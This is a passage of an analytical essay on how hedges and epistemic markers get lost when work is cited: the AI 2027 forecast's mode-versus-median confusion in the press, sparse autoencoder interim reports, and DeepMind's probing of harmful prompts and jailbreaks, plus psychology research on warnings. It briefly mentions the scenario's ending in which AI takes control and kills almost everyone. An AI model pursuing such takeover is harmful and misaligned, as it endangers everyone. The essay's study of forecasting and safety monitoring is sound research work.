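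AI 2027 discusses uncertainty in two boxes further down the page. The first, at the end of the 2026 chapters, explains that the forecast up to then mostly extends existing trends, while events in 2027 depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, which is much harder to predict. It calls the pace of progress during 2027 "roughly our median guess", though progress might be up to about five times slower or faster. The median seems to refer to the speed of progress, not the year in which it happens, but a reader who sees "2027" and "median guess" so close together could easily conclude that 2027 was the authors' median date, which the footnote denies. The second box, at October 2027, compares predicting the strategy of superhuman AI to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

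Alexander qualified the date in the subtitle of his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*, which reads "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, but they kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because "it would be annoying to change". Other team members, including Alexander, had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would move more slowly about four times out of five.

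In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 interview, Lifland confirmed that one practical reason for not moving the story to 2028 or 2029 was the amount of work it would have taken. He also said the team wrote a second ending partly because a single one might have made them seem more confident than they were.

### Mode and median

The mode of a forecast is the single most likely date, and the median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance. Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 spread her probabilities for AGI like this (the numbers are invented):

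| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | 5% in total | 5% |
| 2027 | 15% | 20% |
| 2028 | 13% | 33% |
| 2029 | 11% | 44% |
| 2030 | 9% | 53% |
| After 2030, or never | 47% in total, under 9% in any one year | |

Consider a forecaster whose mode for the arrival of AGI is 2027 and whose median is 2030. She can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year and also offer odds of four to one against AGI arriving by the end of it. Her median is later because AGI can't arrive before the present but could arrive decades from now, so her distribution has a long tail of later years. A reporter who compared her mode with her median would find a three-year "delay" even though she hadn't changed her mind.

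The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a correction published in January 2026, gives the actual figures. When AI 2027 was published, 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. When Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, his median was 2038. The scenario's date was originally Kokotajlo's median, and it came to be the most likely year rather than the median only when his median moved.

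Lifland's account in the AXRP interview was slightly weaker than the group's. He said that nearly everyone on the team saw 2027 as "one of the most likely years, or close to the modal year".

He also explained why the most likely story can be atypical. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome each month is that nothing extraordinary happens, so a writer who always chose the most likely event would produce a story without surprises. But the chance of at least one surprise over three years is 1 − 0.97^36, or about 67%. The team included some unlikely details for this reason, and others because a detailed story needs them. Lifland thought the particular goals they gave the AI systems had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

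### Forecasts and model outputs

The group also distinguishes a model's output from an "all-things-considered" forecast, which is a person's estimate after adjusting for whatever the model leaves out. In April 2025, two versions of the group's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms human programmers. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the model might be wrong or missing something and because other methods pointed to later dates. He added a year to get 2031 for AGI.

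A model can produce two different central dates. Its parameters are uncertain, so forecasters usually run it many times with different values and take the median of the results. They can also run it once with every parameter set to its median. Suppose that AGI requires two consecutive steps, each equally likely to take one, two or nine years. The median for each step is two years, so the single run gives four years. But five of the nine equally likely combinations take at least ten years, so the median of all the results is ten. The example is extreme, but the AI Futures Project warns that the two dates sometimes differ significantly.

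### What the press made of it

In the week of the launch, The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) described the scenario as rigorously researched science fiction that uses the group's "best guesses about the future as plot points", which kept part of the marker. Lifland omitted the marker in the same article when he said, "We took what we thought would happen and tried to make it engaging." He may have meant the general course of events, since he didn't think AGI was more likely than not to arrive in 2027.

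A month later the New York Times published an interview with Kokotajlo, Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), under the heading "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". The heading turned the scenario's year into the forecast and placed AI domination earlier than the scenario does. In the racing ending, AI systems don't effectively control everything until about 2030.

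The larger wave of errors came after the group released a new model at the end of December 2025. Its website displayed a date for each milestone, calculated by default from Lifland's median parameters. Several newspapers reported that the authors had postponed the end of the world, and in January the AI Futures Project objected to three errors. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Some compared the old mode with a median-based date, either the new model's single run with median parameters or, in the Washington Post, Kokotajlo's new median as well. Some presented the website's default dates as Kokotajlo's view. The group named these outlets:

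| Outlet | Implied confidence in 2027 | Compared the old mode with a median-based date | Presented Lifland's default as Kokotajlo's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inc | Yes | No | No |
| Daily Mirror | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Washington Post | No | Yes | Yes |

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* supports the complaint about comparing dates. The article correctly describes 2027 as "the most likely year" for AI to automate coding. It then reports that the new model puts this in the 2030s "rather than 2027" and gives 2034 for superintelligence. This comparison leaves out the forecasters' medians, which were already later than 2027 when they published the scenario, although the article quotes Kokotajlo as saying, "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published". The article also reports a delay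 of about three years, although 2027 to 2034 is seven. The three years presumably came from comparing the old model with the new one.

The complaint that the Independent attributed Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo is weaker. The article attributes 2034 to the group's modelling and separately gives Kokotajlo's own estimate of "around 2030", with his remark that it was very uncertain. But it presents his remarks as an explanation of the new model, although according to the AI Futures Project he made them in November, a month before the model came out. A reader could reasonably have thought that he was endorsing the model's dates.

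Inc's article was much less accurate. As a reader's blog reproduced it, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) begins, "Daniel Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027." In the scenario, OpenBrain spends April 2027 trying to align one of its models. Superintelligence comes months later, and in only one of the two endings does AI kill almost everyone, in 2030. The article presents the prediction as something the authors "announced" and doesn't indicate that 2027 was a mode, meaning the single most likely year.

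Inc also wrote that Kokotajlo "forecasts superintelligence will land in 2034". His median for AGI was then December 2030, and the 2034 date apparently came from the website's default settings. The AI Futures Project listed Inc only under implied confidence, but the article also wrongly presented Lifland's default as Kokotajlo's view. The group was therefore too lenient on Inc and a little hard on the Independent.

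The 2034 date for superintelligence wasn't Lifland's forecast either. His median for AGI, a less demanding milestone, was January 2035. He said he had set that date about a year and a half earlier than the model's output, which puts the model's AGI date at around mid-2036. Superintelligence could hardly arrive two years before AGI, so 2034 and 2036 are presumably different kinds of central estimate, one from a single run with median parameters and the other from many runs.

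eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) repeated 2034 too, though it tried to preserve the authors' uncertainty by calling 2027 only a central estimate. This altered the marker. A central estimate would normally be a median or an average, and the authors' medians were later.

### What the authors admitted and changed

The AI Futures Project called the comparisons between modes and medians "wrong, but tricky", because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode "very prominently". The admission is fair, since a reporter in January 2026 could find 2027 in the title and 2034 on the new website, but had to read a footnote or Alexander's blog to learn that the old medians were later than 2027.

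The group added a paragraph to the introduction of *AI 2027* on November 22, 2025, before the January articles. In it, they said that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 was their most likely year when they published, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". This moved the footnote's content into the main text. But the paragraph doesn't give the medians, so readers still had to look elsewhere to compare the old and new forecasts.

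After the articles appeared, the group also changed the model website's default from Lifland's parameters to Kokotajlo's. The old page had a note in its top-left corner that the dates used Lifland's parameters, but reporters missed or ignored it. Since reporters usually want Kokotajlo's view, they are now less likely to report the wrong person's dates. Visitors may still mistake one author's settings for the whole group's forecast.

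A reader commenting on the correction suggested using consistent "words of estimative probability", the kind of vocabulary gwern drew on for his confidence tags. That would have helped with the articles that implied certainty, but it wouldn't have prevented the other errors, because the reporters had exact dates and misunderstood what the dates measured.

### The title

The title *AI 2027* contains the authors' modal year for AGI but doesn't label it as a mode. People who cite the scenario have to use the title, even if they never read the introduction, so it spreads further than any of the epistemic markers. Readers who know only the title would reasonably assume the authors expected AGI in 2027.

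Yudkowsky criticized the title "AI 2027" in the December 2025 LessWrong thread about Open Philanthropy. He wrote that it sacrificed the authors' credibility "on the altar of pretending to be a prophet" for a short-term gain, at the expense of people who had been more cooperative. He hadn't objected earlier because he didn't expect objecting to have any effect.

Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had complained before publication. They had interviewed Yudkowsky for advice early in the project, but probably before they had chosen a title. For a time Kokotajlo had argued for "What Superintelligence Looks Like", which resembles the title of his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. The EA Forum's link to the scenario used his preferred title as a subtitle. A summary posted there with *AI 2027* also kept the uncertainty, describing "plausible paths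 to superintelligence before 2028".

Another member of the project replied that the team had clearly never claimed to be sure of the date, and that they had told one plausible story, set close to their most likely year, and had said so on the website. The reply is accurate about the website, but Yudkowsky was complaining about the title, and people who see only the title miss the website's caveats. Even in the same thread, a commenter listed the title alongside forecasts of AGI by 2027 as an example of short timelines.

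Others thought the title mattered less. One commenter, who considered the authors' timelines too aggressive, argued that nobody would hold the title against them if AI had clearly become extraordinary by the end of 2027, and that if it hadn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have spared them criticism. This is probably right about how critics would react, but a later year would still have been closer to what most of the authors believed. Another commenter said that people who expect AGI soon should say so loudly, so that others can correct them if they are wrong. That is a good reason to publish a date, but the title could have used one that matched the authors' medians.

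In 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, again with a year in the title. It describes how governments and companies could slow down AI development to make it safer. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, explained that the plan "is not a prediction of what will happen".

### Later forecasts

The January correction lists the medians for AGI that Kokotajlo and Lifland held at different times:

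| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when work on the first draft began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The group treats a bare year as the middle of that year. So between publication and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by three and a half. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, but subtracting 2027 from 2034 gives seven years, which is double Lifland's change and nearly triple Kokotajlo's. The same list shows that Lifland's median had moved to a much earlier date while the team was writing.

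The AI Futures Project's longer history of Kokotajlo's medians treats his 2020 estimate of a "point of no return", his 2023 estimate for automating 99% of fully remote jobs and his April 2025 estimate for the intelligence explosion all as dates for AGI. Part of his apparent change of mind may therefore come from changes in the question, as with Cotra's estimates. The figures for 2018 and early 2020 are the group's own guesses, based on probabilities he had entered on Metaculus, a forecasting site.

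In the summer of 2026 the authors reported that their timelines had shortened slightly since April. They estimated that AI was progressing at about 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo favored about 75%, which would bring an "automated coder" in mid-2027. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. At 60%, the date would be early 2028. This milestone comes before AGI, so comparing these dates with his median of December 2030 would repeat the newspapers' mistake in the opposite direction.

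The forecasters also changed the conditions attached to their forecasts. From then on, the dates assumed that AI would develop as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, but the forecasters admitted that they hadn't thought much about this, and that some of them had assumed the opposite. Some of the forecasts labeled "all-things-considered" therefore hadn't fully accounted for possible delays. Quoting a date without the new condition now makes AGI sound more imminent than the forecasters think it is, unless they consider a deliberate slowdown very unlikely.

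Coverage from people close to the field has been more accurate than the January newspaper articles, but it still contains errors. Rodriguez gave Kokotajlo's median in September 2025 as 2029, which matches his August estimate, and mentioned the 10–20% chance he gave to a long plateau. But she gave his median at publication as 2027, although it had already moved to 2028 by then.

A website that tracks AI predictions lists the scenario, under *Daniel Kokotajlo et al. (AI 2027)*, as a forecast of superintelligence with "Predicted arrival 2027" and doesn't mention a mode or a median. The forecast's status is "Open" because 2027 hasn't ended. If superintelligence doesn't arrive by the end of that year, the site will presumably record a failed prediction, although by Alexander's account the authors thought a slower course of events was about four times as likely.

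## Interim research reports on sparse autoencoders and the papers that cite them

Academic papers list their sources by title, so a warning in a forum post's title, unlike one in an opening note, can reach people who see only the reference list. Two Alignment Forum posts about sparse autoencoders, from 2022 and 2025, have such warnings in their titles, and later experiments have tested the claims in both.

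A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers want to find the features in them, meaning properties the model represents, such as whether a text is in French. This is hard because networks seem to store more features than there are numbers in a list by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network trained to separate the features. It turns a list of activations into a much longer list, whose entries are called latents, and then uses them to approximate the original list. A training penalty discourages it from using many latents at once. If this works, only a few latents are active on any input, and each stands for something a person can recognize.

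### The 2022 interim report

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge wrote *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* in December 2022, while working at Conjecture, an AI safety company. They labelled it interim in the title, noted near the top that it was "not intended to be a polished research product", and repeated in the conclusion that it was only an interim report. They also hedged individual results where they reported them.

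Nobody knows which features a real network uses, so it is hard to check whether an autoencoder has found them. The team therefore began with artificial activations. They picked random directions as the true features, twice as many as there were dimensions, and made each activation by adding a few of them together. Some features appeared more often than others, and some tended to appear together. After training an autoencoder on this data, they matched each true feature with the most similar learned one and averaged the similarities, where 1 is a perfect match.

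With a suitable penalty, the autoencoder recovered the true features almost completely, even with up to eight times as many latents as features. This slightly surprised the team, who had thought it might reconstruct the data well using the wrong features.

The team then tried the method on a small six-layer language model that they had trained on Wikipedia. They had no true features to compare with, so they looked for signs that had accompanied success on the artificial data. For instance, an autoencoder with more latents than it needs should leave some permanently inactive, and two autoencoders that are both large enough should learn the same features. But no latents went inactive even in the largest autoencoder, and autoencoders of different sizes often learned quite different features. The team concluded that they couldn't be sure they had found the right settings, and listed several possible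 explanations, including training errors, autoencoders that were still too small, and the possibility that real models have no consistent "true" features.

If the autoencoders were too small, the model had to be storing more features than the largest one could hold. That implied over 100,000 features in a model whose internal lists had 256 numbers, or about 390 features per number. Conjecture's team called this "very weak, tentative evidence" and said they were "not at all confident in that result yet". Sharkey later wrote in a comment that he regretted giving the figure. He had the impression that many people "read too much into this" despite the qualifications, and he thought leaving out either the number or the language-model results could have prevented the misunderstanding.

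Sharkey's regret is a reason not to rely too much on inline markers. The hedges were beside the number, where they are hardest to lose, and readers apparently still overrated it. This is only his impression, since he named no text that misused the figure. But 100,000 is easy to remember, and phrases such as "very weak" don't give readers a range or a probability to remember with it.

He didn't regret publishing early. He estimated that the post had sped up this line of research by between 0.1 and 4 months, and noted that two teams, one of them at Anthropic, had used the method or a slight modification of it in 2023. The interim label made it easier to publish at that stage. A more cautious team might have held back the toy result until the language-model experiments worked.

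### What citing texts kept

What follows is a hand reading of a few texts, not a rate.

*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) omits "[Interim research report]" from the post's title in its reference list and places the post in "AI Alignment Forum, volume 6, pages 12–13". The Alignment Forum has no volumes or page numbers. The "12–13" may be the post's date, 13 December, misread by citation software. Readers of the entry miss the warning and get the false impression that the post appeared in a journal or conference volume.

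The citing sentence also claims more than the interim report showed. Yan and colleagues wrote that early studies demonstrate that sparse autoencoders "can recover interpretable directions in both toy transformers and LLMs" (large language models), and cited the interim report with two other works. The report's clear success was on artificial data that didn't come from a transformer, and its result on a real language model was inconclusive. One of the other two works does support the claim about language models, but readers can't tell from the grouped citation which source supports which part.

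Yan and colleagues cited later studies to caution that the features sparse autoencoders learn can be unstable and that the method may do worse than simpler ones at steering a model's behavior. They did not warn readers about the report itself.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) cites the report alongside three other works when introducing sparse autoencoders as a popular tool "with the aim of" separating a network's representations into readable features. The citation credits the report for an idea and doesn't rely on its results, so little is lost by omitting the report's limits. An interim report can be the proper source for an idea even if its experiments later fail.

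Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, kept the label when it cited "Interim Research Report: Taking Features Out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders" in a post about understanding and steering Llama 3. The reference names the Alignment Forum but credits only Sharkey. In the sentence that cites the report, Goodfire calls sparse autoencoders the most successful class of tools of their kind so far. That judgment depends on work done after 2022, so readers can correctly infer from the label that the report is not the evidence for it.

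One of the two reference entries kept "interim", and none of the three citing sentences described the results as preliminary. This fits the expectation that a label in the title is more likely to survive citation than a note in the body, but three texts are too few to establish it. Even where the label survives, people who read only the main text don't see it, because the citation there is a bracketed number or "Sharkey et al., 2022".

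The brackets may also make the label easier to drop. Forum authors often put tags such as "[Replication]" before a title, and someone preparing a reference list could reasonably treat them as filing information. Hedges within the wording of a title are harder to remove. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, lists a workshop paper under its full title, "Compressed computation is (probably) not computation in superposition", and a later preprint whose title has "likely" in the same position.

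Shi and colleagues don't cite either of the two forum posts, but they show how a reference list could preserve a marker from the body of a text. They added comments to many of their entries, including "not peer reviewed" and "Preliminary research update". Beside a 2025 report by Chris Olah, Nicholas Turner and Tom Conerly, they noted that "the authors label their own confidence in it low". Someone has to read the source for its markers and write the comment, but a reader checking the reference will then see the warning, even if it never appeared in the source's title.

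### When later work replaces the post

Some authors now skip the interim report. The introduction to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) traces sparse autoencoders from Anthropic's 2022 work on superposition straight to two papers from 2023. Sharkey supervised one of these, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which applied the method to real language models. Its researchers reported, from case studies of a few features, that each had a single recognizable meaning and predictable effects on the model's output. This paper is a better citation than the report for evidence about language models. Authors who cite it instead give the report less credit for the idea, but they don't need to repeat the report's caveats.

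Even formal publications can be hard to trace. "Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" can look like two papers because the conference version is listed under Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), while Sharkey and others cite the preprint as "Cunningham et al."

Whether the old caution is still necessary depends on which claim an author repeats. Other researchers replicated the result on artificial data in 2023. The team's worry that the method might be too expensive for the largest models also looks less serious now that researchers have extracted millions of features from state-of-the-art models, though that doesn't show it was cheap.

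It is still doubtful that an autoencoder recovers the features a real network uses. Sharkey's team had reasoned that an autoencoder's features can be wrong in many ways but there is "only one way to be right", so agreement between large autoencoders would be a sign of success. Later work gives reasons to doubt that there is a single right answer. Greenspan and colleagues describe how a larger autoencoder can split a general "scientist" feature into separate ones for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. If the number of features depends on the size of the autoencoder, there may be no fixed answer to whether a model has over 100,000.

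A high score on the standard tests doesn't prove that a sparse autoencoder has found what a model learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* reports that standard quality scores were broadly similar for trained models and for models with random weights, which have learned nothing. In 2026, Shi and colleagues reported that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several tests.

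Sharkey also wrote in a comment that the sparsity penalty probably makes autoencoders underestimate how strongly a feature is present. A reader worked out a simple example in which an autoencoder with a single latent has to reproduce the number 2, and its loss is the squared error plus the size of its answer. Answering 2 gives a loss of 0 + 2 = 2, while answering 1.5 gives 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, so training pushes it toward the wrong answer.

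Authors can now drop the "interim" caveat when they say that sparse autoencoders find readable features in language models, but they need a stronger caveat if they say that the autoencoders recover a model's true features.

### DeepMind's 2025 progress update

In March 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team would give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority. The full title also labels the post, in brackets, as the team's second "Progress Update". LessWrong's podcast lists Neel Nanda first, but the post's byline starts with Lewis Smith and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, so papers could cite it under Nanda's name or Smith's.

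"Progress update" is a weaker warning than "interim research report", because companies also use the phrase for finished work. Google DeepMind explained in its first update, in April 2024, that these posts collect short pieces that "didn't yet meet our bar for a paper". The second update opens with a similar note, that the team "didn't consider" the pieces a good fit for a paper. Readers who see only the label miss both notes. The podcast is a reading of the whole post, so its listeners hear the note.

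Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful user requests because people care about it for reasons unrelated to interpretability. The standard tool is a linear probe, which learns from labeled examples how to weight each activation and adds up the weighted values. The team trained linear probes on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2, one of Google's open models, and compared them with probes that could use only a few of an autoencoder's latents. The main test used different datasets and unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are phrasings designed to get around a model's safeguards. The team expected the autoencoder to do well because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

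Linear probes did best, with an AUROC of about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Probes using a single latent couldn't fit the training data, while those using about 20 latents could but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

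The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. These probes scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts, presumably in AUROC, but less than 0.002 lower on familiar ones. The autoencoder seems to have discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

Smith and colleagues wrote that they "can't make confident extrapolations" from these results to all cases where the data changes, and that the probing results alone weren't enough to justify changing direction. The autoencoder had also helped them find flaws in their data. One of its most useful latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team fixed this and similar flaws before the main comparison, so the linear probes also benefited from what the autoencoder had revealed.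 They added that they weren't calling sparse autoencoders useless or saying that "no one should work on them".

### One post, two claims

The post's title joins an experimental finding to a decision about research priorities, but the finding was only part of the reason for the decision. A co-author explained in the comments that the decision also rested on other failed attempts, known defects of the method, and the rarity of convincing successes, and found it "kinda awkward" to present this overall judgment together with research that was "just one factor" in it. The post includes the other reasons, but a paper that cites it for "DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders don't work" merges the finding with the decision and overstates both.

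Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed what the experiment shows even about sparse autoencoders. He thought an autoencoder might split a model's activations perfectly into understandable parts and still give no advantage at this kind of detection. He took the result as evidence against the idea that detectors work better when they rely on a few understandable concepts. The DeepMind author replied that if the method is to be justified by its usefulness, it should help with tasks people care about, and that a large gap suggests the autoencoder failed to find the right concepts.

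Another commenter in the same discussion suggested that the autoencoder might have learned the model's own version of "harmful intent", slightly different from the one in the test data. If so, it could represent the model faithfully and still do worse in the comparison. Smith and colleagues had considered similar explanations and guessed that several were partly true, so a careful citation would report the gap and leave its cause open.

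A LessWrong curator featured the post partly for its caution, saying it seemed "pretty well-calibrated about the extent of the update", meaning that the authors hadn't changed their minds more than the evidence justified.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a parallel study that Smith and colleagues discuss in their post, supports the narrow claim about detection. It compared the methods on many more datasets and also found that sparse autoencoders fell short of strong alternatives, though the researchers couldn't rule out that they were useful for other tasks. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda were authors of both. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers described their results as "substantially more negative" than those in a post from a few months earlier. Anyone still citing the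 earlier post would give too favorable an impression of the results, even if they kept its epistemic markers.

The evidence on controlling a model's behavior is more mixed. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used publicly available autoencoders to make a model resist jailbreaks and reported that this outperformed the alternatives it tested. Shi and colleagues list a 2025 paper whose title states that even simple methods steer models better than sparse autoencoders, and a 2026 preprint titled "Steering LLMs? Actually, sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines". These results don't contradict the DeepMind experiment, which was about detecting harmful requests. They do make it more important that the DeepMind team qualified its result by predicting that the method would still be useful in some situations.

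The DeepMind team's summary of linear probes as "really good and cheap" needs more qualification now than it did in 2025. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that linear probes could detect harmful intent in 12 models, using only 100 labeled examples of each kind. But the paper warns that a high AUROC can hide poor performance in use. One existing classifier had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts when false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless ones.

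*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a similar problem with the probes themselves. On an independent set of prompts, its probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, and a cutoff chosen on one dataset didn't carry over to another. Smith and colleagues included such requests in their test and still got a nearly perfect AUROC, but AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, not whether a particular cutoff works.

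## Whether readers remember a warning at the top of a post

Authors who cite a post from memory can repeat its warning only if they remember it. Someone who remembers a claim as settled has little reason to reopen the post and check.

Users of the EA Forum argued about this in a thread on whether authors should read the existing literature before they post. The original poster worried that an accessible blog post might influence decisions more than it deserved, and suggested that an epistemic status would reduce the risk. One commenter thought such notes clearly don't work, citing source amnesia, which is remembering a fact but forgetting where it came from. The commenter added that how heavily Scott Alexander hedged a post seemed to have little to do with how widely people later cited it. Even if this is right, it doesn't show that the notes fail, since people can cite a post widely and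 repeat its note every time.

When asked for evidence, the commenter conceded having cited none, but doubted that laboratory studies would generalize to forum posts. The commenter was "pretty sure" of having seen people cite LessWrong and Slate Star Codex posts as more authoritative than their epistemic-status notes suggested, but admitted forgetting the titles.

The person who had asked for evidence looked up an experiment on source amnesia. Healthy adults in it often forgot which of two experimenters had told them a fact, but rarely forgot that one of them had. A note might be as easy to forget as the first detail or as hard to forget as the second. The same reply suggested that a note can work even if readers forget it. Someone who reads "just ideas to play with" may take the whole post as speculation and keep treating it that way after forgetting why. To test this, researchers would have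 to ask readers weeks later how much they believe the post's claims and whether they recall the note. No one seems to have done this with forum posts.

In *Potential downsides of EA's epistemic norms (which overall seem great to me)*, MichaelA cited research on the "continued influence effect", the tendency to keep using information after learning that it is false. He concluded that opening notes have some value but don't make it "totally 'safe'" to publish claims without checking them. He had studied psychology but described himself as "a bit rusty", and he based his conclusion mainly on the abstract of one paper.

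### Warning people before they read

*Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang, 2010) reports two experiments. In the first, 125 psychology students read a fictional account of a minibus crash, printed as 14 short messages. According to the fourth message, the passengers were elderly people returning to their nursing home. For 100 of the students, the eleventh message contained a police correction that the passengers were not elderly.

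After 15 minutes on an unrelated task, the students answered 20 questions, including why the uninjured passengers had trouble getting up the embankment. A scorer who didn't know which version each student had read counted the answers that relied on the passengers being old, such as that they were frail. Each group had 25 students.

| What the students read | Average number of answers relying on the false detail (out of 20) |
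|---|---|
| The story with no correction | 5.06 |
| The story with the correction | 4.04 |
| A general warning, then the story with the correction | 3.36 |
| A specific warning, then the story with the correction | 2.12 |
| The story with a correction that also identified the passengers as college hockey players | 2.22 |

Students given the general warning read that the media sometimes publish things without checking them, and were asked to read carefully. Students given the specific warning read that people keep relying on information after someone has corrected it, and were asked not to do the same. The examples were belief in Iraqi weapons of mass destruction and jurors who use inadmissible evidence. Compared with the correction alone, the specific warning cut reliance on the false detail roughly in half. The general warning cut it by about a sixth, which could easily be chance in groups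 this small.

Of the 100 students who read the correction, 26 didn't report it when asked. Among those who did, the general warning worked significantly better than no warning and about as well as the specific one. A general warning seems to help mainly people who also notice the specific error.

The second experiment combined the specific warning with the hockey-player explanation. The average number of answers that relied on the false detail fell to 1.04, but 17 of the 42 students in that group still used it at least once. The researchers asked the last 17 students they tested whether they had believed the correction. The seven who had doubts relied on the false detail about as much as the ten who believed the correction (1.29 answers against 1.30). The groups are tiny, but the result suggests that people can believe a correction and still reason from the false detail.

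The general warning, which is the closest match to a typical epistemic status such as "speculative, may contain errors", had the weakest effect. The specific warning explained how readers go wrong, without identifying which detail would turn out to be false. A forum author could imitate it by writing "You will probably remember my conclusion and forget that I give it 30%". This would be unusual in an epistemic status, but the experiment gives some reason to try it.

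The experiment makes notes look better than they probably are on the forum, because students had a correction to apply and the warning helped them apply it. In the second experiment, another group read the specific warning and a story with no correction. They relied on the false detail in 4.64 answers, not much below the 5.06 of students who had read neither warning nor correction. This was sensible, since they had no reason to doubt the detail. But forum readers are often in a similar position. They learn from the note that something in the post may be wrong, but they can't learn from the rest of the text what it is.

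Other differences favor forum readers. They can reopen a post, while the students couldn't turn back a page. Many of them are used to epistemic-status notes, and they may be more suspicious than first-year students. Ecker and colleagues review earlier research in which suspicion of the official reasons for the Iraq war explained nearly a third of the differences in people's belief in false reports about it. Delay favors the students, who waited 15 minutes, whereas a forum reader may cite a post years later.

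The correct response to the warning also differs, since the students should have ignored the false detail completely, but a reader should give a claim marked 30% some weight without relying on it. A reader who halves their confidence after reading a note might end up too confident or not confident enough.

The warnings did not make students remember less of everything else. All the groups recalled about five of eight unrelated facts, such as where the minibus had landed. This is somewhat reassuring for authors who worry that an opening note will spoil the rest of the post.

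### Before or after

Research on a different memory error supports putting notes at the top. If people study a list like "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream", about half of them later recall the word "sleep", which wasn't on it. Warning them about this error before they see the list reliably reduces it, while a warning afterwards helps less. By that evidence, a closing remark like Hua's "I am fairly confident in the core claims here" comes too late to affect how readers take in the text.

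However, *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* reports that correcting misinformation afterwards ("debunking") worked better than preparing people for it in advance ("prebunking"), although both helped. The results are compatible if corrections work better because they name the false claim, which a general warning can't do. Charbel-Raphaël's retrospective review, which graded his claims one by one, is closer to debunking than his original note was, but it reaches only the people who come back to read it.

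The lingering effect may also depend on the kind of information. Ecker and colleagues explain the effect partly by people's reluctance to leave a gap in a story. The crash story made more sense if the passengers were old, and replacing the old people with hockey players filled the gap. In a 2026 economics experiment, participants learned that a signal about a company's quality had been irrelevant. If the signal consisted only of an analyst's recommendation, it then moved their beliefs by about one percentage point or less. If bare numbers are that easy to discard, a scenario such as *AI 2027* should be harder to unlearn than a date in a table.

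### Hedges inside the sentence

Hedging a claim inline can affect whether people repeat it at all. Liu and Fox Tree, in *Hedges enhance memory but inhibit retelling* (2012), studied precise quantities in spontaneous speech, some of them hedged and some accompanied by the word "like". When listeners retold a conversation, they were more likely to include a quantity that was unmarked or marked with "like" than one that was hedged. But hedges helped their memory when they answered questions about what they had heard, so they were apparently leaving out hedged details they could have recalled.

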